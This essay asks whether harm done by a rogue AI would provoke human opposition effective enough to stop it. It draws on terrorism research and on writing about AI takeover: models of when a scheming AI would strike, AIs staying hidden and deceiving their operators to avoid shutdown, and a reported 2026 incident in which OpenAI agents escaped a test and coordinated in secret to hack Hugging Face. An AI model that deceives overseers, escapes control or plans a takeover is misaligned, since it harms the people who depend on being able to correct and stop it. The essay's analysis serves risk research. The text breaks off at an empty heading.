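# Whether harm caused by a rogue AI would mobilize effective human opposition

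## How public backlash weakens violent groups

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of the people responsible for it. The term does not cover an AI that a person uses to do harm. If someone uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the culprit is a human criminal, and the police know roughly what to look for.

Armed groups that kill carelessly often lose the public support they depend on, and some of them collapse. Political scientists have studied this pattern for decades, mostly among terrorists and guerrillas, and they disagree about how strong it is. If a rogue AI began to hurt people on a large scale, they might likewise turn against it, and their resistance might help stop it. Whether the pattern would hold for an AI depends on why backlash weakens human groups.

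Backlash here means the support a group loses and the resistance it provokes by doing harm. Effective opposition means action that stops, contains or removes the rogue AI. New rules alone do not count, and neither does public anger, since a crowd can protest a bombing without stopping the bombers.

*The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2004), defines violence as indiscriminate when the killers choose victims for their membership in some group, regardless of what each person did. The definition does not depend on how many people are killed. As an example of indiscriminate violence, Kalyvas's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* cites German patrols in occupied Athens that answered the death of a soldier by shooting the first fifty people to come down the street. The Vietcong, by one estimate, assassinated as many as 50,000 people over a decade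 and a half, but Kalyvas classes those killings as selective because the killers picked out each victim individually.

### From a killing to a collapse

A small armed group hiding in a city needs places to sleep, money, recruits to replace the members it loses, and neighbours who keep quiet about what they see. If a bomb kills a street full of shoppers and people conclude that the group planted it, some sympathisers may stop giving money, a landlord may tell his lodgers to leave, and young people who might have joined may stay at home. Losing this support weakens the group, but it is in greater danger if someone who knows a name or an address passes it to the police or a rival group, and they act on it.

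Once a violent group loses public support, one loss can lead to another. *Loss of external popular support can hasten the demise of a VEO* (2012), a research summary from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, describes how this happens to a violent extremist organization (VEO). Former members help the government, and more members leave. The group goes into hiding, where its remaining supporters grow isolated and disenchanted, and it makes bad decisions that speed its decline. Eventually it gives up terrorism or falls apart.

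Informing is the hardest of these steps because the group may punish it. Kalyvas reports that in Bangladesh in 1971, a man guided an army column to a rebel hideout and came home to find his three sons dead and a daughter kidnapped. People inform when someone can protect them afterwards. If a government raids a village and then leaves, the villagers will tell it little on its next visit, no matter how much they hate the rebels.

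START rated the evidence for the whole sequence as anecdotal. Scholars had collected examples, such as Italy's Red Brigades and Peru's Shining Path, but had not separated the effect of losing support from the effects of the groups' other problems.

### How terrorist campaigns end

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin (2009) made the most ambitious attempt to do better in *How Terrorism Ends*. She combined case studies and a long history of terrorism with a database, and Cronin (2010) explains how she built it. She started with a list of more than 800 groups and kept 457 that had run sustained campaigns of attacks, had political goals, deliberately targeted noncombatants and did not belong to a state. Most were short-lived, with a mean life span of between five and nine years.

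Cronin sorted the endings into six kinds:

- the capture or killing of the leader
- negotiation
- success
- failure
- defeat by force
- a turn to some other activity, such as crime or insurgency

In *How Terrorism Ends*, Cronin classifies loss of popular support as a type of failure, along with infighting and not passing the cause to a new generation. She thinks violent groups lose support in several ways, including through "targeting errors and backlash."

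The political scientist Max Abrahms (2010), reviewing Audrey Kurth Cronin's *How Terrorism Ends*, interpreted Cronin as saying that backlash against bloodshed is "the most common" way for groups to leave terrorism. In *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends* (Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues, 2011), he qualified this with "arguably". Cronin's own wording in 2010 is milder still. She writes that support erodes for several reasons, and that "quite often" the reason is a group's own miscalculation.

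Two bombings are repeatedly cited as attacks that turned the public against the attackers. In August 1998, the year of the Good Friday peace agreement, a splinter group called the Real IRA bombed the town of Omagh in Northern Ireland and killed 29 people. Cronin lists the attack among the errors that strongly repelled the public a group hoped to win over. In November 2005, Islamist bombers attacked hotels in Amman, the capital of Jordan, and killed 60. Abrahms writes that the attacks "dramatically eroded" support for al-Qaeda and its affiliates throughout the country. He does not quantify the loss of support in either case, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The consequences also differed. The Real IRA had outraged the population it claimed to fight for. Al-Qaeda had supporters and hiding places in other countries, so it survived the loss of its Jordanian sympathisers.

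Some of Cronin's other examples show that killing a chosen individual can provoke a backlash, as indiscriminate violence can, if the public cares about the victim. The Red Brigades repelled Italians by killing the politician Aldo Moro. The Basque group ETA murdered a popular young councillor and declared a ceasefire after the public reaction. It later ended the ceasefire, so a group can sometimes outlast public anger.

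The historian Richard English raised a more general doubt in the roundtable. The groups in Cronin's database differ so much in place, period and belief that some historians will wonder whether they share any pattern. English admired the book and did not press the point far, but the doubt is more serious when the pattern is extended to machines, because they differ more from human groups than those groups differ from one another.

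### Why obedience stops buying safety

Disgust is one reason that killing civilians backfires. Kalyvas adds another, which would apply even to people who felt no disgust at all.

A threat works by making obedience safer than disobedience. If rebels kill only informers, villagers who do not inform can expect to live, so most will keep quiet. If the rebels start killing villagers at random, keeping quiet becomes as dangerous as informing. Joining a rival force may then be the safer choice if one nearby can offer even a little protection.

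Much of Kalyvas's evidence comes from the German occupations of the Second World War. In Poland, where the Germans terrorised people with little regard for what they had done, members of the underground were in some ways safer than people who stayed out of it. They carried better identity papers and had answers ready for the police. If the Germans threatened to arrest them, the organisation could find them a new home and new documents. People outside the underground trusted in their innocence and took fewer precautions, which often proved fatal. According to a German report from the occupied Soviet Union, ordinary citizens there similarly believed that one side or the other would eventually shoot them if they stayed with the Germans, so the partisans seemed the better choice.

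Kalyvas conjectures that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war. He has many examples but almost no controlled comparisons, so nobody knows how many people would have joined the partisans without it. He also limits the claim to places where people can defect to a rival side, because terror can produce passivity where they can't. Greek psychiatrists who studied wartime Athens found most people paralysed by the daily expectation of some unknown misfortune. Kalyvas argues that anger turns into armed resistance only where an organisation exists to make use of it.

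By the same logic, a rogue AI that killed people regardless of what they did would give them a reason to resist, but they would still need others to resist with.

### When violence against civilians works

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) provides evidence against Kalyvas's conclusion, using a more careful test than Kalyvas had available. It examines Russian artillery fire on settlements in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 villagers. The shells came from two bases. Gunners at Shali followed a doctrine of firing at random times and for varying periods, whether or not they had seen any enemy. At Khankala, most of the shelling was due to drunkenness or accident. These patterns suggest that the army was not choosing villages for reasons that would also explain what the rebels did next.

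Of the settlements within range, 73 were shelled and 74 were not. Lyall matched each of 159 strikes with a similar settlement that had not been shelled, comparing population, poverty, altitude, recent rebel attacks and other factors. He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled settlements and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the matched ones. Attacks therefore fell by 0.51 more in the shelled settlements, a reduction of about 24 percent. Lyall found no significant rise in attacks in neighbouring villages, so the rebels had not simply moved there.

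Lyall suggests that shelling can calm an insurgency by turning villagers against the rebels. The villagers see that the rebels cannot protect them, and may blame them for drawing the fire and press them to stop. He did not have the data to test this directly, and he warns against using a 90-day result to predict who wins a war.

The most important fact about the study for rogue AI is that a state carried out the violence. The Russian army got its shells, pay and soldiers from Russia, so Chechen villagers who hated it had very little support to withdraw. A rogue AI with its own secure supplies might be in the army's position, while one that depended on help from the people around it would be in the rebels' position.

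There is statistical evidence that killing civilians makes groups of the second sort less likely to survive. *How Terrorism Ends* (Nawaz 2017), a dissertation with the same main title as Cronin's book, followed 480 terrorist groups active between 1980 and 2011 and estimated how the average number of civilians each group killed in its home country affected its chance of surviving. Groups that killed more civilians tended to end sooner. Violence itself was evidently not a handicap, since groups that launched more attacks tended to last longer. Nawaz also found that a bad reputation was associated with a group's demise, as one would expect if public opinion was part of the cause.

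This correlation could have another explanation, however, because mass killing also provokes governments, and an army can destroy a group without help from the group's former supporters. In *Live and Let Die*, a draft study of 760 groups between 1970 and 2016, Kahn (2024) examined how groups ended as well as whether they did. Governments were more likely to destroy groups with moderate death tolls than either the least or the most lethal groups. Kahn's explanation is that states have little reason to act quickly against the weakest groups, while the deadliest may have grown strong enough to survive.

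Kahn's findings do not contradict Nawaz's outright. Kahn counts all deaths, including those of soldiers, and leaves out of the main analysis the groups that went inactive, which is how one might expect a group that lost its support to end. But the upper end of that curve is a reason not to rely on backlash. An attacker that survives the middle range, where it is dangerous enough to alarm people but still weak enough to beat, may become harder to remove as it does more harm.

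In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms examined 28 groups and found that those attacking civilians more often than military targets systematically failed to achieve their policy aims. A rogue AI might not face this disadvantage, because it might not want any concessions from governments.

### Four conditions for backlash

Public backlash tends to weaken violent groups, though there are exceptions that follow a fairly regular pattern. We can expect it to bring a group down when four conditions hold.

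1. The group needs people. Even human groups can loosen this tie. START notes that money from a foreign state or a global network can stand in for popular support, and Cronin observes that terrorist groups are usually small and lack the broad following that guerrillas have.

2. People notice the harm and blame the group for it. What they believe matters more than what happened. Kalyvas points out that a killer who picks victims at random, but whom people take to be choosing carefully, gets the benefits of selective violence. And as Lyall's villagers suggest, blame can land on somebody other than the side that fired.

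3. The group does not avoid such harm. Plenty of groups do. In Nawaz's data 29 percent never attacked civilians at all, and the IRA gave warnings before its bombs went off in order to keep civilian deaths down. Those that go on killing indiscriminately often do so, on Kalyvas's account, because they cannot tell their enemies from everyone else.

4. Opponents can act before the group wins. Cronin's groups typically had years in which to alienate people, and they faced states that were far stronger than they were. Argentina shows what can happen when the stronger side is the one doing the killing. Armed leftists there set out to provoke the army into indiscriminate violence, expecting the public to rise against it. The army did as they had hoped, Kalyvas writes, but it wiped them out in the process, and the public had nobody left to join.

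## The case that harm would unite people against a rogue AI

The record of terrorist groups gives some reason to hope that harm would unite people against a rogue AI. Killing civilians backfires for many of these groups, even though they have relatives, neighbours and people who share their cause. A rogue AI would have no such ties, and it would run on machines owned by the people it was attacking. Some writers also expect weaker AIs to reveal the danger early, to a public that already distrusts the technology.

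### An attacker without a constituency

People forgive their own side for harm that they would not forgive in strangers. *Afghan civilians are much more tolerant of harm from the Taliban* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2014) reports a survey of 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces, the heartland of the Taliban insurgency. Few villagers would have given a stranger an honest opinion of the Taliban, so the researchers asked about policies instead, and told some villagers that the Taliban or ISAF, the NATO-led foreign force, endorsed the policies. They inferred support for each side from how its endorsement changed the answers. Villagers whom ISAF had harmed supported it less and the Taliban a good deal more. Harm from the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban much less than harm from ISAF reduced support for ISAF.

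An optimist would put a rogue AI in ISAF's position, or a worse one. It would belong to no tribe, church or nation, and it could not claim to be avenging anyone's dead. Its victims could also turn to governments, police forces and armies, which would have strong reasons to fight the AI and would already provide the organisation that Kalyvas thought anger needed.

ISAF's own history fits this argument poorly. Like the Russian army in Chechnya, it got its money and soldiers from abroad, and it stayed in Afghanistan for thirteen years regardless of how many villagers it alienated. An AI might also gain supporters by secretly taking one side in a human conflict, and a few people might knowingly side with it.

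### Machines with owners

An AI needs chips and electricity even if it doesn't need human allies. People own the data centres, pay the power bills and can turn the machines off. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) is pessimistic about AI on the whole, but it notes that the special chips for training large models are scarce and extremely difficult to make, which gives governments something to monitor and restrict. A lost data centre would also be far harder for an AI to replace than a lost rifle is for a guerrilla.

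United opposition can help only if someone knows which machines to turn off, is willing to do it, and has a switch that works. Cappelen and colleagues point out that any shutdown switch has some chance of failing. They are very strict about that chance because they want humanity to survive for thousands of years, over which small risks add up. A switch that usually works would still be very useful against a single rogue AI.

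Their other worry is more troubling here. AI becomes harder to give up as people build it into their work and institutions. A hospital that relied on AI to run its wards would be harmed by shutting it off, and might well hesitate if it wasn't sure its own AI was involved.

### Why the weakest AIs might attack first

An AI that planned to seize power would have to decide when to strike, and it could easily strike too soon. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) argues for optimism on this basis in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*. The principle is named after a video-game player who became famous for charging at the monsters while his team was still planning the attack, which got them all killed.

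Suppose a thousand AIs are secretly preparing to take over the world, and each would need ten years to have a good chance of success, say 80 percent. None of them knows how long it needs. Their guesses average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, so most are roughly right. But the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest guess. When titotal ran this simulation many times, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, and never close to ten.

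If each AI is as likely to guess too low as too high, and the guesses are independent, every extra AI halves the chance that none of them attacks too early. With three AIs that chance is one in eight, and with ten it is about one in a thousand.

titotal also tried a version in which developers release better and better AIs over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years to one, and the guesses become more accurate. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker struck 7.6 years too early.

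A failed attack of this kind would be a warning shot, an early and limited harm that reveals the danger of a larger one. titotal expects even a small warning shot to cause an enormous reaction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, air passengers had to remove their shoes at security checks for the next twenty years. After several failed AI attacks, governments might ban advanced AI before anyone built a system capable of winning.

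If malicious AIs were rare, there would be fewer warnings, but titotal thinks people would have plenty of well-behaved AIs to help them fight. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their paper, are less confident in such allies. They say that making an AI safe might make it less capable, so the safe AIs could be weaker, and that unsafe AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity even with safe ones around.

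An obvious objection to titotal's argument is that a patient AI would allow for its own uncertainty and behave well until it was almost sure to win. titotal accepts that some AIs might do this but doubts that all would. Waiting is also risky, because investigators might uncover the plan, developers might shut the AI down, or a rival AI might act first. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might act even with a very low chance of success.

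This answer shows that a patient AI would probably not be the first to attack. But it could attack later, so the early failures help only if people use them to find the AIs that are still hiding or to make the next attack harder. titotal suggests that exposing one AI might panic the others into striking at once, before a crackdown. That would reveal the ones that panicked, but the most patient might stay hidden.

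The simulation also has weaknesses of its own:

- The guesses might not be independent. A thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same estimate, so for this purpose they might count as a single AI.
- An early attack is not necessarily a failed one. With ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 of the ten years, and titotal does not work out how likely it would be to succeed.
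- Fast progress can reverse the result. In one of titotal's own variations, a takeover is so hard at first that even overconfident AIs plan for many decades. Later models that need only a year overtake them, and the first attack comes from an AI that is ready.

A reader of titotal's earlier essay, *the first agi will be a buggy mess*, objected that by the time an AI worked well enough to attack, its developers would have removed the faults that might make it fail. One reply in the same discussion was that winning takes more ability than attempting an attack, so an AI between those two levels would give a warning by trying and failing. Nobody knows how wide that gap is or how long developers would take to cross it.

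Inept attacks could also make people complacent, but titotal thinks this would matter only if there were few rogue AIs, because people would find it hard to dismiss a series of attacks that kept getting better.

### Moral backlash

A warning shot would have more effect on a public that was already suspicious. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that generations of stories about dangerous machines, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, had prepared people to hate AI, and that only a trigger was needed to connect these old fears with real products. He said people treat harmful things as evil to limit their spread, and once they saw AI as evil, they would shun anyone associated with it.

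Miller argues that stigma would lead landlords to refuse to rent to AI researchers and parents to disown them, so many would find other work. Investors would sell their shares. The stigma would then spread to suppliers, until chip makers, cloud-computing firms, banks and lawyers stopped dealing with AI companies. Governments would find it easier to pass bans, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War, and to enforce them, because people would report anyone they caught developing the technology.

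Most of Miller's triggers are ordinary harms caused by people, such as lost jobs, AI pornography, and terrorists hacking self-driving cars to cause pile-ups. None of these requires a rogue AI, so the argument predicts hostility to the AI industry more directly than action against one system. Public shame may drive away a company's engineers and investors, but it would not work the same way against a rogue AI that has already escaped, because that AI no longer has engineers.

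Opposition to AI in general could help somewhat against a rogue AI. A cloud company that wanted nothing to do with AI would be less likely to knowingly host a rogue one, and people suspicious of AI might report strange events sooner. Miller expects some of the researchers who leave AI to go into cybersecurity, where they could help defend against a rogue AI.

### Accidents that lead to a ban

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have worked out a more careful version of the idea that harm would turn people against AI. They start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity, and they call the ways this argument could be wrong "survival stories". The four main ones are that the science proves too hard, that humanity bans the research, that powerful AIs lack the goal of destroying humanity, and that people can reliably detect and disable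 the AIs that have that goal.

The ban faces three obstacles. People do not agree that the danger is real, governments and companies hope to gain much from powerful AI, and each fears that its rivals will carry on if it stops. On the first obstacle, Cappelen and colleagues quote a 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said that industry had yielded to the state in the world wars because everyone could see the emergency, whereas AI had so far produced only "a line on a graph".

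An accident could create an emergency that unites people against a rogue AI. It could also make it easier for rivals to stop together by giving them something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused the accident. But a small accident may not persuade anyone, and accidents large enough to do so are less likely. An AI would also have to be clearly to blame, and people would have to believe that the developer couldn't prevent a repeat by adjusting the system.

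The number of deaths something causes evidently doesn't determine how strongly people react against it. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States, although it injured nobody. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, but no comparable bans have followed.

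Cappelen and colleagues then object that ordinary safety work, by preventing small accidents, may remove what would have prompted people to prevent a large one. They imagine that in 2030 an AI tries to destroy a small city and safety technology stops it. Since the city survives, nobody restricts AI. By 2040 developers have built a stronger system, which gets past the old safeguards and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time.

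Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that anyone should allow a destructive accident to happen. Preventing a particular accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and it certainly spares the victims. In their reply to critics, they stress that they do not support causing accidents, but want people to be ready to press for a ban when an accident happens.

Their own paper also offers a way out of the dilemma, because it allows that a near-accident might be enough to trigger a ban. The AI that tried to destroy the city and failed is a near-accident. Safety work that stops such an attempt therefore removes the trigger only if the attempt is kept quiet. Whether a ban follows depends on whether the people who stopped the AI tell everyone else, and how convincing their evidence is.

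A successful ban would keep developers from building the next dangerous AI, but somebody would still have to find and stop one that was already running.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. If an AI killed a few people, the companies that profit from it could call the deaths a technical glitch and promise to fix it. If it nearly killed everyone, the ban might come too late. There might also be no early warning, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was strong enough to win.

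Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on unemployment, one of Miller's triggers, to mobilise opposition. Companies cannot easily pass off mass job losses as a glitch, and trade unions already exist to organise the workers affected. Sterri and Skjelbred think the losses would have to come quickly. If they came slowly, workers might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills, and governments could placate them with small concessions.

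Cappelen and colleagues reply that workers' protests have usually delayed machines without stopping them. The Luddites failed to keep machinery out of the English textile industry. Their best counterexample is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers from pumping their own petrol. They add that angry workers in the United States have little influence on AI policy in China.

Unions would at least organise public anger. But a union that wants to protect jobs will target employers and AI developers, so it is no better suited to tracking down a rogue system than the backlash Miller describes.

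### Building resilience in advance

Warning shots might leave people less prepared for later harm, though the hope that they would help assumes the opposite. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales imagines AI causing many harms at once, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. Dealing with one uses up money and staff needed for the others, much as Covid at its worst left British hospitals with little spare capacity. After enough disasters, people may become defeatist and their institutions may stop working properly. An AI takeover that would have failed against a healthy society might then succeed.

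Bales concedes in a footnote that dramatic accidents might instead encourage careful regulation, which could reduce other harms from AI. He sets this possibility aside because he is exploring how things could go badly wrong. His paper therefore gives us reason to doubt that repeated attacks would strengthen people, but it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

If repeated harm can exhaust a society, people might do better to build its resilience beforehand, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend entirely on giving AIs the right goals or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

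An earlier essay, Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, applied the same idea to a fight between humanity and AI. It argued that the odds in such a fight are not fixed, and that improving them might be easier than ensuring every AI had acceptable goals.

Resilience would make the rest of the hopeful case easier to believe. If hospitals could treat patients without their computers, and engineers could restart a power grid by hand, people would have longer to work out what was attacking them. They could also turn off machines on suspicion alone, because doing so would cause less damage.

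The difficulty is building the defences in time. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. That slow pace would delay economic upheaval, but it would also delay the organisations that have to build the defences. In the United States, these organisations already seem to be falling behind. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to the country's critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. The more an electricity or water company relies on AI, the more it will cost to turn the machines off.

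## The case that opposition would not form or would come too late

A sceptic can accept that people would hate an AI that killed their neighbours but doubt that their hatred would stop it. The AI might give people no reason to hate it until they could no longer resist. It might do harm openly and defeat everyone who fought back. Or people might rely on AI so heavily by then that fighting it would do them too much harm.

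These three arguments concern evasion, superior force and dependence. The evasion argument requires an AI that is patient and understands people well, whereas the superior force argument requires only one strong enough to overcome opposition. The best-known form of the dependence argument does not require a rogue AI. An objection that defeats one argument may therefore not affect the others.

### An AI that gives no warning

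In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that such an AI would evade opposition: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots."

Proponents of this view argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. If killing a few people early would turn everyone else against it, it could foresee this and wait. Cronin found that terrorist groups quite often lost support through their own miscalculations, but their record would be a poor guide to an AI that did not miscalculate.

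Yudkowsky and Soares think weaker AIs might cause visible disasters, but they doubt that people would respond by stopping the stronger ones. If a terrorist used an AI to start a pandemic, AI companies could say that the real danger was misuse and that they needed to quickly build an AI that could defend against pandemics. The harm also would not necessarily grow in proportion to the danger, since an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

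Yudkowsky and Soares also think that small incidents make people complacent. Researchers have already caught AIs lying and trying to escape, mostly in contrived tests, and by August 2025 the two thought the world had barely reacted. In *The Lemoine Effect*, another supplement, they write that weak early signs have left researchers "inoculated against concern".

Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is Covid. Nobody has settled whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but they think the possibility alone should have ended the riskiest research on making viruses deadlier. That research went on largely as before. They do think people react to shocks, but with whatever plan they already have. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might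 lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in government had the ban ready.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) is similarly pessimistic. It lists eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce effective action, including that it come early enough, strike people as sudden and shocking, and turn them against AI development. A cyberattack on a power grid might not turn people against AI development, because the obvious response is to buy more AI for defence. The post concludes that a warning shot meeting all eight conditions may never come. But its worked examples are pandemics, cyberattacks and military uses, in which people are mostly directing the AI, and it leaves rogue AI for future research. It also counts success as restraining AI development in general. People would probably agree more easily on the narrower aim of hunting down one AI that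 has attacked people.

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics about AI risk considered a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people. Such incidents would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent. This suggests that even a terrible attack might not convert them to Yudkowsky's view of AI, but it doesn't suggest that they would leave the attacker alone.

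Evasion works only if every AI that might attack is patient, or if people learn nothing from the impatient ones. titotal denies both, and expects the most overconfident AI to attack first and fail. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that some AIs would be impatient, since they also expect weaker AIs to cause visible disasters. Their disagreement with titotal is about what people would do next. titotal concedes that the argument fails if an AI improves so quickly that it goes from harmless to unbeatable before anyone can react. He thinks such a sudden jump is extremely unlikely, and adds that weaker AIs might still attack before any AI made that jump.

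Events since the book came out have given titotal some support. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) notes that little about the hack was new, yet it seemed to change the mood in AI policy. People could evidently still become concerned, though a change of mood falls well short of effective opposition.

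The evasion theory is also hard to test, because a patient hostile AI would look just like a harmless one. Years without an attack would fit the theory that AIs are safe at least as well as the theory that hostile ones are waiting. If many AIs had passed up good chances to do harm, it would be reasonable to fear them less.

### Outnumbered

According to the argument from superior force, AIs could defeat people even if people saw the danger and resisted. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a well-known version in 2022. He argued that AIs would not need to be cleverer than people to win, because there could be so many AIs.

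It takes far more computing to train an AI model than to run it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumed that an AI able to do more or less any intellectual work would arrive in about 2036:

- Training the model takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
- The computing that trained the model could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year.

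That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more machines to run more copies.

These guesses from 2022 were about a machine that did not exist, and they are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, started instead from one company's actual hardware. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day, that output matches the thinking of 80 million people. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, it matches the work of only 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent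 interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covered only work that AI could already do, so it does not mean that AI could replace 7 million people in everything they do.

The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about how AI might develop, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its compute to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human.

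All three calculations count the copies that the owner of the hardware could run. A rogue AI would have to take the hardware from its owner, or use it without the owner noticing. Karnofsky accepted that people's power to unplug servers would hinder hostile AIs, but this did little to reassure him. He thought a large population of AIs would find some way to get machines that people could not switch off, for instance by recruiting human allies or deceiving the companies that ran them.

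He also considered the objection that people would see warning signs and stop the AIs early. He guessed that there would be some signs, but he compared the situation to a civil war or revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. The AIs might behave well, apart from scattered incidents, until such a chance came.

A reader replied that people would also start fighting quickly, and with better reason, since an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, whereas the sides in a civil war want different things. The reader seems right about motive, but Karnofsky's argument is stronger on timing, because the AIs would choose when to start and people would have to organise afterwards.

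His argument assumes that the AIs would cooperate with one another. titotal doubts this because he thinks thousands of AIs with different training would be chaotic, and even the rational ones could not trust each other when others might be irrational. Any AI that joined a secret alliance might also gain a great deal by betraying it.

The Hugging Face incident counts against titotal's argument on this point. Ajeya Cotra helped investigate it with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In an interview, she and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describe more than a thousand AI agents communicating in secret, dividing up the work, and sometimes sacrificing their own chances of success to help the group. But these were all OpenAI's agents, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether they would have worked with a rival company's AIs.

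Numbers would also count for less against good defences. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a paper from RAND, an American research organisation, that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure even from attack by a superintelligence. The post supports the idea partly because the same defences would work against a person using a superintelligence as a weapon, but it describes the job as difficult.

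### A shutdown that came too late

People would not need perfect defences if they could switch the AI off, but a shutdown could come too late. In an exercise in Washington, a group of AI experts and current and former government officials played out a crisis based on *AI 2027*. According to one player, the AI rebelled very conspicuously, and the players shut down servers worldwide. This took a few months, and by the end a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players judged that they had lost, and most thought the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find some way to regain power.

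The players had also switched off every AI that might have helped them find it. That was arguably their worst mistake, but leaving the AIs on would have been risky too. To match a superintelligence, the defending AIs might have needed to act faster than people could supervise them, and the players would then have had to let AIs they did not fully trust run the war.

A game like this can reveal a weakness in a plan. The players had a clear warning, the will to act on it, and control of the machines, which is nearly everything the hopeful case depends on. They lost because they were slow and missed some copies of the AI. Any plan that relies on a shutdown should address both problems.

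The game cannot show how likely the outcome is, because the players only imagined what a superintelligence surviving on a few computers could do and decided that it would win. An AI in that position has lost the enormous numbers on which Karnofsky's argument depends, so their verdict rests on the disputed assumption that it would be clever enough to manage without them. It was also a single game, and the account comes from one player about a year later.

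*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Repeating the exercise helps a little because it can show whether different groups make the same choices, but four runs are no better than one at showing what an AI could do.

### Too useful to switch off

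The players in Washington were willing to turn everything off, but a society that could not feed itself or pay its soldiers without AI might not be.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these institutions can't function without people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. About 60 percent of US national income goes to workers, who spend much of it.

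If AI did the work, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which can ignore their citizens because they hardly depend on taxing them. Revolt would also become harder. At present a government cannot safely antagonise the population that supplies its police and soldiers, and some of them may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and a state with advanced AI might predict a protest and break it up before it had any effect.

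People might see all this coming and still fail to prevent it. Any company or country that held back on AI would fall behind those that did not. Companies that profited from AI would spend some of that money influencing governments and public opinion. Some remedies would create new problems. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost their job, people would depend on the state more than it depended on them.

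Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without any scheme or power grab by AI systems, even if every AI did the particular job its owner gave it. But if a rogue AI rebelled late in the process, a general strike would achieve little because nobody would need the workers. The government might want to fight, but it would have to use its own AIs and hope that none of them were among the rebels.

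One good reply is that a slow loss of power gives people time to object while they still have some. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment might interrupt it, as Sterri and Skjelbred hope. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push countries onward regardless, but that is a prediction about politics and could easily be wrong.

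The other reply is that people can depend on AI without depending on the particular AI that has gone rogue. An airline that grounds one type of aircraft can fly the others. This reply is weaker if only a few companies supply everyone. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's compute from 2028. If he is right, switching off one company's models might shut down a large part of the economy, and other companies might not have enough machines to take over the work.

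### A foothold inside an AI company

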